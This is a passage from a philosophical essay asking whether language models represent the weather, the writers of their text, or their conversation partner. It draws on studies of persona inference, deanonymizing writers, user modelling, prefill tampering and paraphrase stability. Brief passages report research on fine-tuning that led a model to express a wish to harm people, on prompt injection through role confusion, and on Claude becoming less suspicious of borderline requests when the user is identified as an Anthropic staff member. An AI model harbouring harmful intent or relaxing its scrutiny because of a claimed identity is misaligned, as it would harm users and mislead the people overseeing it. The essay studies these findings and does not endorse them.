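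Millikan's theory of concepts is more encouraging. She holds that having a concept of something requires a practical, fallible ability to recognise when incoming information is about that same thing again. This is close to perceptual constancy, but she extends it to every medium that carries information. People can recognise a dog by its shape, its bark or the word "dog", and none of these ways is more basic than the others. Some concepts depend entirely on language, because the people who have them can recognise the things concerned only in what others say. She adds that babies learn to recognise words far more easily than people learn to recognise most things when they are physically present. A model that puts "table" together from "ta" and "ble" has made a start on recognising words.

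A person can borrow the concept of uranium from other people through language, but it doesn't follow that a reader could borrow every concept this way. Someone who has never encountered uranium has still handled metal, lifted heavy things and felt heat, and this experience helps them make sense of what they read. If Osorio-Kupferblum is right that statements draw on a stock of remembered experiences, a text-only model has only other text to draw on.

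Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that sensory records alone would not connect a model to the world. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns to predict how the recordings continue. This network would link the word "dog" to the look and sound of dogs, but only by linking some parts of the recordings to others. It would have no more contact with dogs than a language model has. The recordings would carry far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard this as a difference of degree. Both systems would still need a function that concerns dogs.

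The argument is persuasive about reference. If the right function is enough, a text-only model could have states about the weather without ever having felt rain. The argument gives weaker support to the parallel with perception. A child who hears "It's raining" can go to the window and, over time, learn when the words are a reliable sign of rain. A text-only model can't look, though it can learn something when the weather station's figures support Claire's message. But the Sherlock Holmes stories also agree with one another about Baker Street, because Arthur Conan Doyle wrote them all. To use agreement between texts as a guide to the world, a model would have to keep track of where each text came from.

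## The authors of the text as the distal object

Events influence text through the people who write about them, so writers are a more direct cause of what a language model reads than the events they describe. Writers are also a more dependable cause, because a novel, a lie and a mistaken forecast all have writers but no event that matches the description. If a model learned to track one hidden cause through everything it read, the writer would be a good candidate.

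### Why prediction rewards guessing the writer

Suppose a text begins, "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that". Facts about rutabagas are little help in predicting the next words. It helps more to know what else a person who believed this would believe. The example comes from Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, an early statement of the view that language models infer properties of whoever produced the text. Andreas describes writing as a chain like the one behind Claire's message, with desires as well as beliefs leading to the intention to communicate. The model receives only the sentence, but the ideal prediction takes the writer into account:

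P(next word | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next word | writer, text)

The sum covers every kind of writer who might have produced the text so far. A network need not calculate the sum explicitly, but the closer its predictions come to it, the more the network behaves as if it had weighed the possible writers.

Andreas tested the idea on an invented encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each a list of ten statements by a single author. Type A authors believe one set of statements, type B authors believe another, and type O authors believe both sets, contradictions included. A small network learned to predict the articles without any labels for the authors. Halfway through an article, a probe could identify the author's type from the network's hidden state with 98% accuracy, which is about as good as possible. If the two sets are equally large and don't overlap, one type O author in 16 draws the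 first five statements from a single set by chance, so even an ideal guesser would be right only 97.9% of the time. Andreas also started the network from the average hidden state for type A articles, and it then wrote like a type A author 89% of the time.

Andreas describes a similar result from real reviews. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a film review was favourable, and fixing that unit at a high or low value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. The unit tracked the attitude a reviewer expressed, which may be a poor guide to the quality of the film.

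Researchers now often call the inferred writer a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. A person may write formally at work and casually to friends, but the way they adapt to each situation stays the same. A persona is rather like the reflectance of a surface, since it combines with changing conditions to produce what the reader receives. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) points out that the training text does not label these characteristics. A model therefore has to infer them.

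*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to the later training that produces an assistant. It suggests that each training example shifts the assistant towards the sort of character who would give that response. For example, a model trained to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests can start expressing a wish to harm people. Training it on the same code doesn't have this effect if the user has asked for insecure code. The request explains the code, which is then no longer evidence of malice, much as a reddish light explains why a green patch sends the eye the same signal as a grey one. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is.

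### Rain and the truthful writer

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how inferences about the writer and the world depend on each other. Suppose the probability of rain in Paris is 0.3, and the probability that a writer is truthful is 0.8. A truthful writer always tells the truth, and any other writer always says the opposite. There are four possibilities before anyone writes anything:

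| Weather | Writer | Probability | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Truthful | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | "It is raining" |
| Rain | Untruthful | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | "It is dry" |
| Dry | Truthful | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | "It is dry" |
| Dry | Untruthful | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | "It is raining" |

If the message is "It is raining", only the top and bottom rows remain. The probability of rain rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63. The probability that the writer is truthful falls from 0.8 to 0.63, because reporting an unlikely event makes the writer a little less credible. If the same writer then says that Paris is in France, which an untruthful writer would deny, the bottom row is also ruled out and rain becomes certain.

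The problem has the same form as separating lighting from surface colour. Let *w* be 1 for rain and −1 for dry weather, and let *t* be 1 for a truthful writer and −1 for an untruthful one. Counting "It is raining" as 1 and "It is dry" as −1, the message is

*m* = *t* × *w*

just as the light reaching the eye is *L* = *E* × *R*. The reader has to discount the writer to recover the weather, and the weather to recover the writer. A reliable rain gauge that recorded rain would show that the writer was truthful, just as the remark about France showed that it was raining.

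The solution assumes that a writer is equally truthful on every subject, just as the brightest-is-white rule assumes that the lighting is uniform. Someone who is honest about geography but not about the weather would mislead the reader, as uneven lighting makes the rule fail. If each sentence independently had an 80% chance of being truthful, the remark about France would be irrelevant and the probability of rain would stay at 0.63.

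Agreement between writers also helps, but only if they are independent. A second writer who separately reported rain would raise its probability to 0.87, while one who had merely copied the first would leave it unchanged.

A pretrained model might not need to solve this problem. A truthful writer in the rain and an untruthful writer in dry weather would both go on to say that the streets are wet, so the model can predict more of this writer's remarks about the weather without telling the two apart. Telling them apart improves prediction only when the text turns to something the model can check, such as geography or another writer's report. Goldstein and Levinstein note that pretraining puts no direct pressure on a model to represent truth. It puts no direct pressure on a model to represent writers either, so Neander's condition about means and ends is as much a problem for treating writers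 as the distal object as it was for rain.

### Learning which sources to trust

Models respond to hints about a writer's reliability. Andreas describes a test by Lin and colleagues with questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. Neither of the last two prompts gave information about the questions, so the model must already have had many of the right answers, and the apparent author affected whether it gave them. However, the Professor Smith prompt also described a wish to be truthful, so it may have worked partly as an instruction.

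Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record affects what a model learns from it later. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion weights on definitions, which matched aliases to people, and on questions and answers about the person behind each alias. Every definition began with one of two random strings, which acted as source names. Definitions from one source always agreed with the answers, while those from the other never did.

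The researchers then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, this time without questions or answers. When they tested it, the model made more use of those from the reliable source. The strings had no meaning beforehand, so the difference must have come from each source's record. This resembles the last step of the rain calculation, in which accuracy on a known fact makes a new claim more credible.

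The effect was small, though it grew with the size of the model. When the researchers asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions from a third source it had not seen before than with those from the reliable source. They could not explain this result, which reversed when they combined the two stages of training. Ordinary text rarely carries such a label, so a model that learned to rely more on an encyclopedia than on an anonymous forum would have to recognise each from its style or layout.

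Hidden states give clearer evidence of whether a sentence is true than of whether its writer is honest. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) studied six open-weight models and their assistant versions. Probes could distinguish true from false statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", almost perfectly. Representing whether such statements are true is part of what a model needs to judge the person making them. The results were less conclusive for 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half by guests and half by paid writers who had never stayed there. On these reviews, assistant training made one model's answers less accurate and another's more accurate, and made little difference to three others.

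### What a text reveals about its writer

Language models can infer much about writers besides their honesty. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) gave models one person's comments from the discussion site Reddit and asked for three guesses at attributes such as income and education. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025), a system built on GPT-4 inferred Reddit users' attributes with accuracies from 85% to 100%. An inference counted as correct only if two of the researchers agreed that it was. But the task may not require a sophisticated model. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that simple classifiers, given a numerical summary of each comment, could often guess a writer's gender, country or personality type better than chance, though their success varied by forum.

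The strongest results concern the writer's identity. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writer of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. One test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers had written for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, named the right person for 55% of the reviews.

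Success in identifying a writer depended heavily on how much of their writing was probably in the model's training data. An earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it rated as very familiar, but of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. Subject matter probably helps too. Fable 5.2 identified the user behind 79% of comments in a Reddit forum on the programming language C++, but only 13% in one on anthropology. Rewriting the text with an AI only partly protected writers from being identified, because clues in the content remained.

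The journalist Kelsey Piper reports in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* (The Argument) that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished column. When she changed the subject and genre, it still named her from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. This was an informal trial with one writer, but the texts had little in common except their author, so it is a good example of the stability that perceptual constancy requires.

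Smaller models can be much less stable across kinds of text. Laubrock, following the psychologist Brunswik's model of perception, treats authorship as a distal fact that a reader has to judge from cues in the text. Probes could tell human from AI writing in German chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but classifiers that only counted words did at least as well. A probe trained on the newspaper articles tended to rank human chat messages as more AI-like than AI ones, evidently because it had picked up features of newspaper writing that meant something different in a chat.

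### A particular person or a type of writer

To perceive the writer of a message in Burge's sense, a model would need a state that picks out that individual and attributes properties such as honesty to them. The writer caused the tokens, but it is harder to show that anything in the model picks the writer out.

Naming the writer is neither necessary nor sufficient for perceiving them. People see strangers as individuals without knowing their names, so the 91 unidentified stories show only that the model could not recognise their authors. A model might also use a name as a label for a style. Piper found some evidence of this when she gave Claude messages from a friend with little published writing, and it named Piper herself and another member of the same circle. Piper thinks that people pick up habits of style from their subculture. If so, Claude had recognised a type of writer and supplied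 the names of its best-known members. One of her readers suggested instead that Claude tends to guess Piper because she is known for testing models this way.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, show how a type can lead to an individual. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, removed direct identifiers, and gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly identified 226 of the users. A description such as "an engineer in Leeds who used to teach chemistry and keeps bees" may fit only one person, but working out who fits it is closer to detective work than to perception. The agent would also reach the same conclusion if someone else had invented all those details, whereas we perceive whoever is actually there.

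A better test would use two strangers of the same type. Suppose a context contains messages from two commuters who are equally polite, well informed and believable, and one of them turns out to have lied about a train. A model that represents only a type of writer should trust both of them less, while a model that represents individuals should distrust only the liar, including in later unsigned messages that use the liar's turns of phrase. In the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the model passed part of this test, since it kept separate records for two sources that differed only in their labels and accuracy. But the label was always there, so the model never had to recognise a source from how it wrote.

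Some researchers have built models with a separate hidden state for the author. *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations* (Soni, Chitale and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this state predicts emotional traits and states such as empathy and distress. The author state was rarely the best predictor on its own, and an average of the ordinary token states generally did best. Adding the author state to the token states improved the results. An author state has the right form to represent one person across several documents, but two people who write alike could produce the same state.

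Even if a model did keep track of individual writers, it would attribute honesty, education or expertise to them, and Burge doesn't think perception can attribute these properties. On his view, a state that represents a particular writer as honest would probably be closer to a judgement about the writer than to a perception of them.

### Texts with several authors, and texts by models

This candidate is harder to state when a text has no single author. If a type A author and a type B author wrote an article together for Andreas's encyclopedia, the network would probably represent it as the work of one type O author, who believes both sets of statements. This would be an illusion much like the Ames room, because it depends on the fact that each article usually has one author. Real committees also produce reports that no single member entirely believes.

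Desai and colleagues tested models on research papers, most of which have several authors. Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of the papers, but the test didn't show whether it had distinguished one contributor from another. Another of their tests comes closer to showing this, because it separates the source of a text's ideas from the source of its prose, either of which could be a person or an AI. Averaged over the four combinations, Fable 5.2 was right about the prose 94% of the time and about the ideas 97% of the time. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did much worse when people had written up an AI's ideas in their own words than on the other combinations. It was right about the prose every time but about the ideas only 30% of the time.

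When a language model wrote the text, it is not obvious whether the author is the model, the company that trained it, the character it is playing or something else. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026), several models wrote posts while playing assigned characters. A classifier picked the right character out of 43 for 32.6% of the posts, against 2.3% by chance, so the text carries information about the character. It also carries information about the company, since Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But even Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by new models, those released in 2026.

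Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. Desai and colleagues note that this fits reports that Kimi's developer trained its models on Claude's output. If so, Claude is a more distant cause of Kimi's texts, and calling these attributions wrong assumes that the author is the nearer cause, Kimi. The same distality problem arises when a writer describes rain, except that here the more distant cause is another model.

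### Ruyant's alternative

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, the philosopher Quentin Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production, meaning the text that ought to come next by their developers' standards. He doesn't think they represent the world or the people who wrote the training text. On his view, what a model represents depends on the norms for using it properly, so a map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon when a tourist tries to use it in Brussels. Developers apply their standards when they filter the training text, often using sources such as Wikipedia as a benchmark for quality, and when they train the model to give responses that people rate highly. Ruyant therefore regards a conversation with a chatbot as a kind of fiction, in which the model helps the user imagine how the conversation would go.

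An assistant's polite, careful answer often resembles nothing that any particular person would have written. The appeal to authors does not explain this, but it makes sense if the model aims at a standard instead of imitating a writer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* similarly holds that assistant training removes much of a pretrained model's flexibility to take on whatever personality fits the context.

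Ruyant gives three reasons for denying that models represent the world directly. Many tokens are fragments of words, which stand for nothing in the world. Models learn from texts and not from the things the texts describe. Their makers also call them models of language. The first reason has little force against hidden states, since the early layers assemble the fragments into words. The second, applied to vision, would imply that people see only light, since the eye receives nothing else, and we don't accept that conclusion. The third concerns what the makers intend, which matters more for a map than for a state that nobody designed.

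Ruyant mainly asks what a whole model represents when people use it as a tool. The answer can differ from what one hidden state represents while the model processes a particular text. A weather map represents the weather, but a smudge on it may be a sign of who last handled it. Similarly, a model could represent appropriate text in Ruyant's sense while some of its states carry information about the honesty or profession of whoever wrote the words in its context. His account fits the replies a chatbot produces better than the messages it receives, because a message like Claire's isn't meant to meet a developer's standards.

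## The conversation partner as the distal object

Unlike the other writers whose words a chatbot has processed, Claire is causing the model's input now. What she types next will depend partly on the reply she gets, whereas a novel stays the same whatever the model predicts. Claire is also one particular person, and Burge holds that perception always picks out a particular thing. Pretraining rewards only prediction, but later training rewards replies that people rate highly, and a good reply often has to suit the person who asked. An internal state could therefore have the function of registering something about that person.

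### Telling the speakers apart

A chatbot receives a conversation as a single sequence of tokens. Special markers show where each turn begins and ends, and label it as coming from the user, the assistant or the developer who set up the chatbot. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes two ways a model could work out who is speaking. It could rely on the markers or on the content, since a short request probably comes from a user and a block of structured data probably comes from software. The model could still use the content without the markers.

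*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that when a passage's style conflicts with its role label, a model's internal record of who is speaking can follow the style. A model that relied only on labels would not distinguish between people who typed as the user, so sensitivity to style is a step towards recognising a person. But this evidence concerns roles, and an assistant's style probably differs from a typical user's much more than one user's differs from another's. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) comes closer to testing this for individuals. Models that took over one side of a dialogue between two people adapted their style to the particular speaker they were replacing.

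### Asking instead of moving

A perceiver can reduce underdetermination by moving. Suppose a distant figure fills an angle whose tangent is 0.18, so that it could be a man 10 m away or a toddler 5 m away. The viewer walks 5 m towards it and the tangent rises to 0.36. If the figure has stood still, its original distance must have been

*d* = 5 × 0.36 / (0.36 − 0.18) = 10 m

and its height is 10 × 0.18, or 1.8 m. It is the man.

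A text-only model can't move around to gather evidence, but in a conversation it can ask questions. In the earlier calculation about rain and truthfulness, the writer's remark that Paris is in France settled the question. A model talking with the writer could ask which country Paris is in, rather than wait for such a remark.

The parallel is limited because the partner reacts to the question. Walking towards the man doesn't change his size, but a liar who recognises a test question can answer it honestly and keep lying about the weather. Claire is also the only source of her answers, so asking her another question gives the model more evidence about her, but more evidence about the rain only as far as she is willing and able to provide it.

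It is also unclear how far models anticipate the effects of their replies. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, point out that pretraining never exposes a model to the consequences of its own output, so it doesn't reward anticipating them. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, propose a test in which the model writes the user's next message. A model that anticipates how people react to its replies should write a message that fits the reply it has just given.

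### A record of the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked for a record of the user inside a 13-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. They had language models write conversations involving users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes to recover these attributes from Llama's hidden states. Then, while Llama answered 30 questions for each attribute, they shifted its hidden states towards one value or the other, such as high or low status. They counted an intervention as successful if GPT-4 could correctly match the answers to the values.

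*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later tested how well a classifier could do on the same conversations using only counts of words and short strings of letters, without a language model.

| Attribute | Probe on hidden states | Classifier on wording alone | Successful interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Gender | 94% | 92% | 93% |
| Education | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 96% | 97% |

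The probes did no better than word counts, so their accuracy is not evidence that Llama had inferred anything about the user. When the word classifier was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on conversations written by Llama, its accuracy on the three attributes tested fell to between 76% and 90%, so some of the clues it had learned were about GPT-3.5's style, not the user. The interventions are better evidence, because altering a record the model never used would not change its answers. In one case, Llama listed direct flights to Hawaii, but said there were none after the researchers set the user's status to low.

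Chen and colleagues also let 19 people chat with the model while a dashboard displayed its apparent beliefs about them. After six turns, the display was right about age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. However, all 19 had degrees, 17 were aged between 18 and 34, and 11 were women, so guessing "adult, college-educated, female" every time would have been right at least 82% of the time. The mistakes are more informative than the score. The model kept suggesting dresses to one man while the dashboard showed him as female. The display was wrong about him, but it apparently matched the model's state behind the suggestions, as one would expect if that state misrepresented him.

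Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used real conversations together with a set of adversarial prompts, and took the model's own opinion of the user as the thing to recover. Their method passes that opinion from one copy of a model to another:

*v* = *A* *h*₁

*h*₂′ = *h*₂ + *B* *v*

The first copy reads the conversation and ends in hidden state *h*₁, which *A* compresses into a list of 128 numbers, *v*. The second copy isn't given the conversation, but *B* adds the information in *v* to that copy's hidden state, *h*₂. Training adjusts *A* and *B* until the second copy answers multiple-choice questions about the user as the model does after reading the conversation.

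The researchers could then edit *v*. In Llama 3.1 8B, this changed 78% of answers about the chosen attribute to the intended value, compared with 21% when they edited the ordinary hidden state and 13% when they added a random vector. Changing the user's apparent intentions also affected which requests the model would help with. But 37% of answers about other attributes changed too, and an edit could change the protagonist of a story the model was writing. Perhaps the model was adapting the story to its reader, or perhaps the edit to gender put "female" into the hidden state without attaching it to the user. To find out, one could make the edit and then ask about someone else in the conversation, such as the user's dentist. If the model also described the dentist as a woman, the state would not be specifically about the user.

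*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) provides further evidence that models use such states. It compares conversations that differ only in whether they hint at the user's demographic group. Across five models, an internal signal correlated with the resulting changes in recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal often reduced the hint's effect more than telling the model to ignore demographics did.

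Many people share an age or gender, but Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, tested responses to particular people. They presented Claude models with 280 user identities, each given as an email address and a note of the user's name and work, and set tasks in which the user's identity should not have mattered. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 chose what to do in a dilemma and rated its confidence that it would actually do it. Its confidence was 5 percentage points lower when the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, than for ordinary users. Well-known AI figures produced larger shifts than invented people with the same employers, so the model was responding to more than the employer. It was still responding to a label, so it would presumably have treated anyone using Askell's name and email address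 the same way.

### Words put in the model's mouth

To keep track of a partner, a model also has to separate the partner's words from its own. Vision has a similar problem, because the image on the retina shifts whenever the eyes move. The scene normally looks still because the visual system compensates for these movements. If someone gently presses the side of one eye, the system doesn't compensate, and the scene seems to jump.

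Users can sometimes write part of the assistant's turn themselves, which developers call prefilling. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prefilled a reply with an out-of-place word, and the models typically said it was an accident. When the researchers also added a representation of that word to the hidden states from before the word appeared, the models said they had meant to use it. This suggests that models compare what appears in their turn with their own earlier states, much as the visual system compares a shift in the image with the eye movement the brain has commanded.

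Asking a model about tampering may suggest the idea to it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) asks directly, with "me" or "not me" as the possible answers. The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) avoids the problem by replacing a word throughout the model's reply and checking whether the model mentions the change unprompted.

G. and Lindsey measured recognition without asking the model anything. They used entropy, which measures how unsure the model is about the next token:

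*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the probability of each possible token. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens split it evenly. Five chat models read their own and one another's replies to the same 20 prompts, and each had its lowest entropy on its own replies. The effect was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and in the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 70B. In OLMo 3 32B, training on example replies produced the effect only when the text carried the assistant's label. After further training on better and worse replies, the effect also appeared when the text carried the user's label or none. G. and Lindsey traced part of the effect to a state that tracks how surprising the latest token is. A model may therefore be responding to predictable text, which is usually but not always its own.

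*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) examined 25 chat models and found that 13 had an internal index separating their own message from those of the user and the developer. Copying this index into a user's message led a model to claim the message as its own. A model must separate its own words from others' to track Claire, but that separation alone doesn't distinguish her from the developer or from anyone whose words she pastes in.

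### Davidson's triangle

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the conversation partner a larger role, as a solution to the distality problem. Thoughts about cows are typically caused by cows, but also by the light that cows reflect and by whatever brought cows into existence. According to *Triangulating on thought and norms*, Davidson thought that a solitary thinker could not solve this problem because nothing in the thinker's own reactions determines which of these causes the thought is about.

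Davidson's solution was to add a second creature. When a child and an adult both respond to a table, a causal line runs from the table to each of them, and the object of their responses is where the lines meet. Each must also notice and respond to the other's reactions. Davidson called this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of finding a distance by sighting an object from two places. *Triangulation Triangulated* (Ludwig, 2011) quotes Davidson's remark that someone "bolted to the earth" could not work out how far away many objects were.

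When Claire reports rain, the rain affects the model only through her, so the triangle lacks the side that would join the model directly to the rain. When the subject is itself a text, such as a poem that Claire and the model are revising, both can respond to its third line and to each other's suggestions about it. On Davidson's account, a text-only conversation could therefore fix the poem as an object of thought much more easily than the weather. Rainfall figures from an automatic station would help with the weather, because the model would then have a causal connection to the rain through the gauge, separate from Claire's view through her window.

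Ludwig doubts that a second creature determines which object a thought is about. When two people gasp at the television news, their gasps share many causes, including the picture on the screen, the signal, the studio and the distant event. In practice we choose the cause that stands out to us. Ludwig argues that this choice relies on how we already classify things, which the triangle was supposed to explain. Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, argues that Davidson never meant to reduce thought to anything more basic. If so, Davidson can perhaps assume that the two speakers find the same things salient. That assumption is reasonable for two people, but it would need evidence for Claire and a language model.

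Burge objects that Davidson demands too much. Davidson held that a creature needs the concept of an objective world to have beliefs, and that only creatures who communicate can have that concept. Burge thinks infants and toads represent objects around them without it, because their perceptual constancies already separate the object from the stimulation. Ludwig adds the example of an adult who takes a shape on a hillside for a man, then walks closer and finds a small withered tree. The same observer supplies both points of view at different times, without a partner. Davidson could reply that his argument was about belief, which requires more than perception does.

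Even if Burge is right that thought in general doesn't require a partner, a text-only model still depends on someone like Claire for reports of the weather. The infant can do without a partner because it has eyes, and the walker because he can go and look, but the model can neither see nor go and look.

### What typing alone can show

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that someone question a person and a computer by teleprinter and try to tell which was which. In his essay *Turing's Test*, Davidson simplifies this to a single hidden object and asks whether the questioner could find out from its typed answers that it thinks. Sensible answers in good English would show that there was thought somewhere behind them, but it might be a programmer's. The programmer could have connected the words to things and given the machine only connections between words. The millions of people who wrote a language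 model's training text are in the same position as the programmer.

Davidson concludes that the interrogator has to see the object respond to things they can both observe. The object's history matters too. He imagines a person who has met only "cogs", which look exactly like dogs, and has learned to call them "dogs". When this person points at a real dog and says "That's a dog", the statement is false, because this speaker's word "dog" applies to cogs. A computer that has met neither animal has no history that could give the word either meaning.

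Millikan would object that people acquire many concepts through words alone. But Davidson says that you don't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, which implies that letters can be enough. A text-only model has never met a dog, but it does correspond with its conversation partner, Claire. By Davidson's standard, she is a better candidate for an object of its thought than almost anything she describes. However, their shared history is short, and the model loses it when the conversation ends unless the system stores notes.

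### The same person throughout

Suppose Claire talks to the chatbot all afternoon. Every message she sends carries the user's label, so we can't tell from the label whether the model is keeping track of her.

| What happens | Style | Person typing | What a model that tracks Claire should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| She turns from the weather to her taxes | Same | Claire | Keep its record of her |
| She loses her temper, or switches to French | Different | Claire | Keep its record of her |
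| She pastes in a letter from her landlord | Different | Claire | Keep its record of her and treat the landlord as someone else |
| Her brother takes over | Perhaps different | Her brother | Start a new record |

A model that relied on labels would handle the changes of topic and language, but would mistake the landlord and the brother for Claire. A model that relied on style might notice the brother but lose track of Claire when she got angry. Some features of the record should also change while the person stays the same. Her anger is a good reason to revise an estimate of her mood, and her French may be a reason to revise an estimate of where she grew up.

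Published experiments cover only parts of this. Holmov and colleagues compared users who state an attribute with users whose conversation only suggests it. They trained probes on stated attributes, following the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), which studied how stereotypes shape a model's picture of its user. In Llama 3.1 8B, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on further statements but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on the hidden states from natural conversations scored 0.72 on statements and 0.70 on conversations. The model therefore seems to represent an attribute in partly the same way whether the user states it or only suggests it, though a probe trained only on statements misses most of what the two cases share.

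In the three models that Holmov and colleagues studied, only about 20% of the representation of a user was specific to that individual. Users' vectors clustered tightly around a default user, who was male, European and middle-income. Like the assumptions built into vision, a default misleads in unusual cases. If Llama 2 has a similar default, it might explain why Chen and colleagues' dashboard was right about men 70% of the time but about women only 59%. Holmov and colleagues leave open how the representation changes over longer conversations.

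There is some direct evidence that models fail to treat a person the same way when the text identifying them changes. When Askell's published email address appeared in the context, Claude was 11 percentage points less likely to be suspicious of borderline requests than with ordinary users. With an address that Zhong and colleagues constructed for her, the difference was only 3.3 points. Both addresses identified the same person, so at least part of the response depended on the address itself.

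A sister of Claire's age, education and manner would be a harder case than the brother. Suppose she takes over in the middle of the afternoon and mentions that she has never been to Paris. A model that tracks Claire should treat the remark as evidence that someone else is typing, while a model that tracks an account or a type of person would more likely treat it as a lie or a mistake by Claire. A human pen friend might also think Claire had lied or misspoken, so a fair test would compare the model with people who know Claire only from her messages.

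## Stability across paraphrase and translation

A model has to handle different wordings of the same message, whether it tracks the rain in Paris, Claire, or only a type of person like her. On a strict definition, two sentences are paraphrases or translations of each other only if each follows from the other. "It is raining in Paris" and "Rain is falling in Paris" meet this standard. "Paris is wet today, bring an umbrella" doesn't, because a city can be wet after the rain has stopped.

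Researchers can look for stability in a model's answers or in its hidden states, and the results may differ. A model might answer two wordings of a question correctly because it memorised a separate sentence for each. It might also form the same hidden state for both wordings but answer one wrongly because later layers use that state poorly. Constancy concerns how a system represents things, so hidden states are more direct evidence of it. Answers show whether the stability affects the model's behaviour.

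### Answers to reworded questions

Earlier language models were very sensitive to wording and format. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which trivial changes to a prompt's format shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, traced much of this sensitivity to how researchers scored the answers. They gave seven models the same benchmark questions under 12 different sets of instructions. For multiple-choice questions, the usual automatic method compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the options and ignores what the model would write. A model that was about to write "The answer is B" could be marked wrong because its first word was not "B". With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90%, with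 a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When a second language model read and marked the written answers, the standard deviation fell to half a percentage point.

Hua and colleagues also asked people to mark a sample of the answers. For 73% of the questions, all 12 answers received the same mark. The figure was highest, at 88%, for a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA. Most of that agreement was probably between wrong answers, because GPT-4.1-mini, the model they tested on those questions, answered only 16% of SimpleQA correctly in tests by Faghih and colleagues.

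The 12 sets of instructions changed how the researchers asked for an answer but not the questions. Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves. They had GPT-4.1-mini write paraphrases, discarded those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, and used two automatic checks to confirm that the original and paraphrase in each remaining pair asked for the same information. People who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with these checks 92% to 98% of the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, one of 13 models in the study.

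| Questions | Correct with original wording | Correct on average over all wordings | Questions whose grade depended on the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 7.7% |

Rewording the SimpleQA questions hardly changed average accuracy, but it changed the grade for almost a third of them. Some of the model's answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the changes largely cancelled out. Across all the models, the share of questions whose grade depended on the wording reached 48%. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were generally steadier. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so today's best models are probably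 steadier still.

There is some evidence about newer models, but it comes from easier tests of stability. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports results for its larger set of 1,037 questions from a law school admission test.

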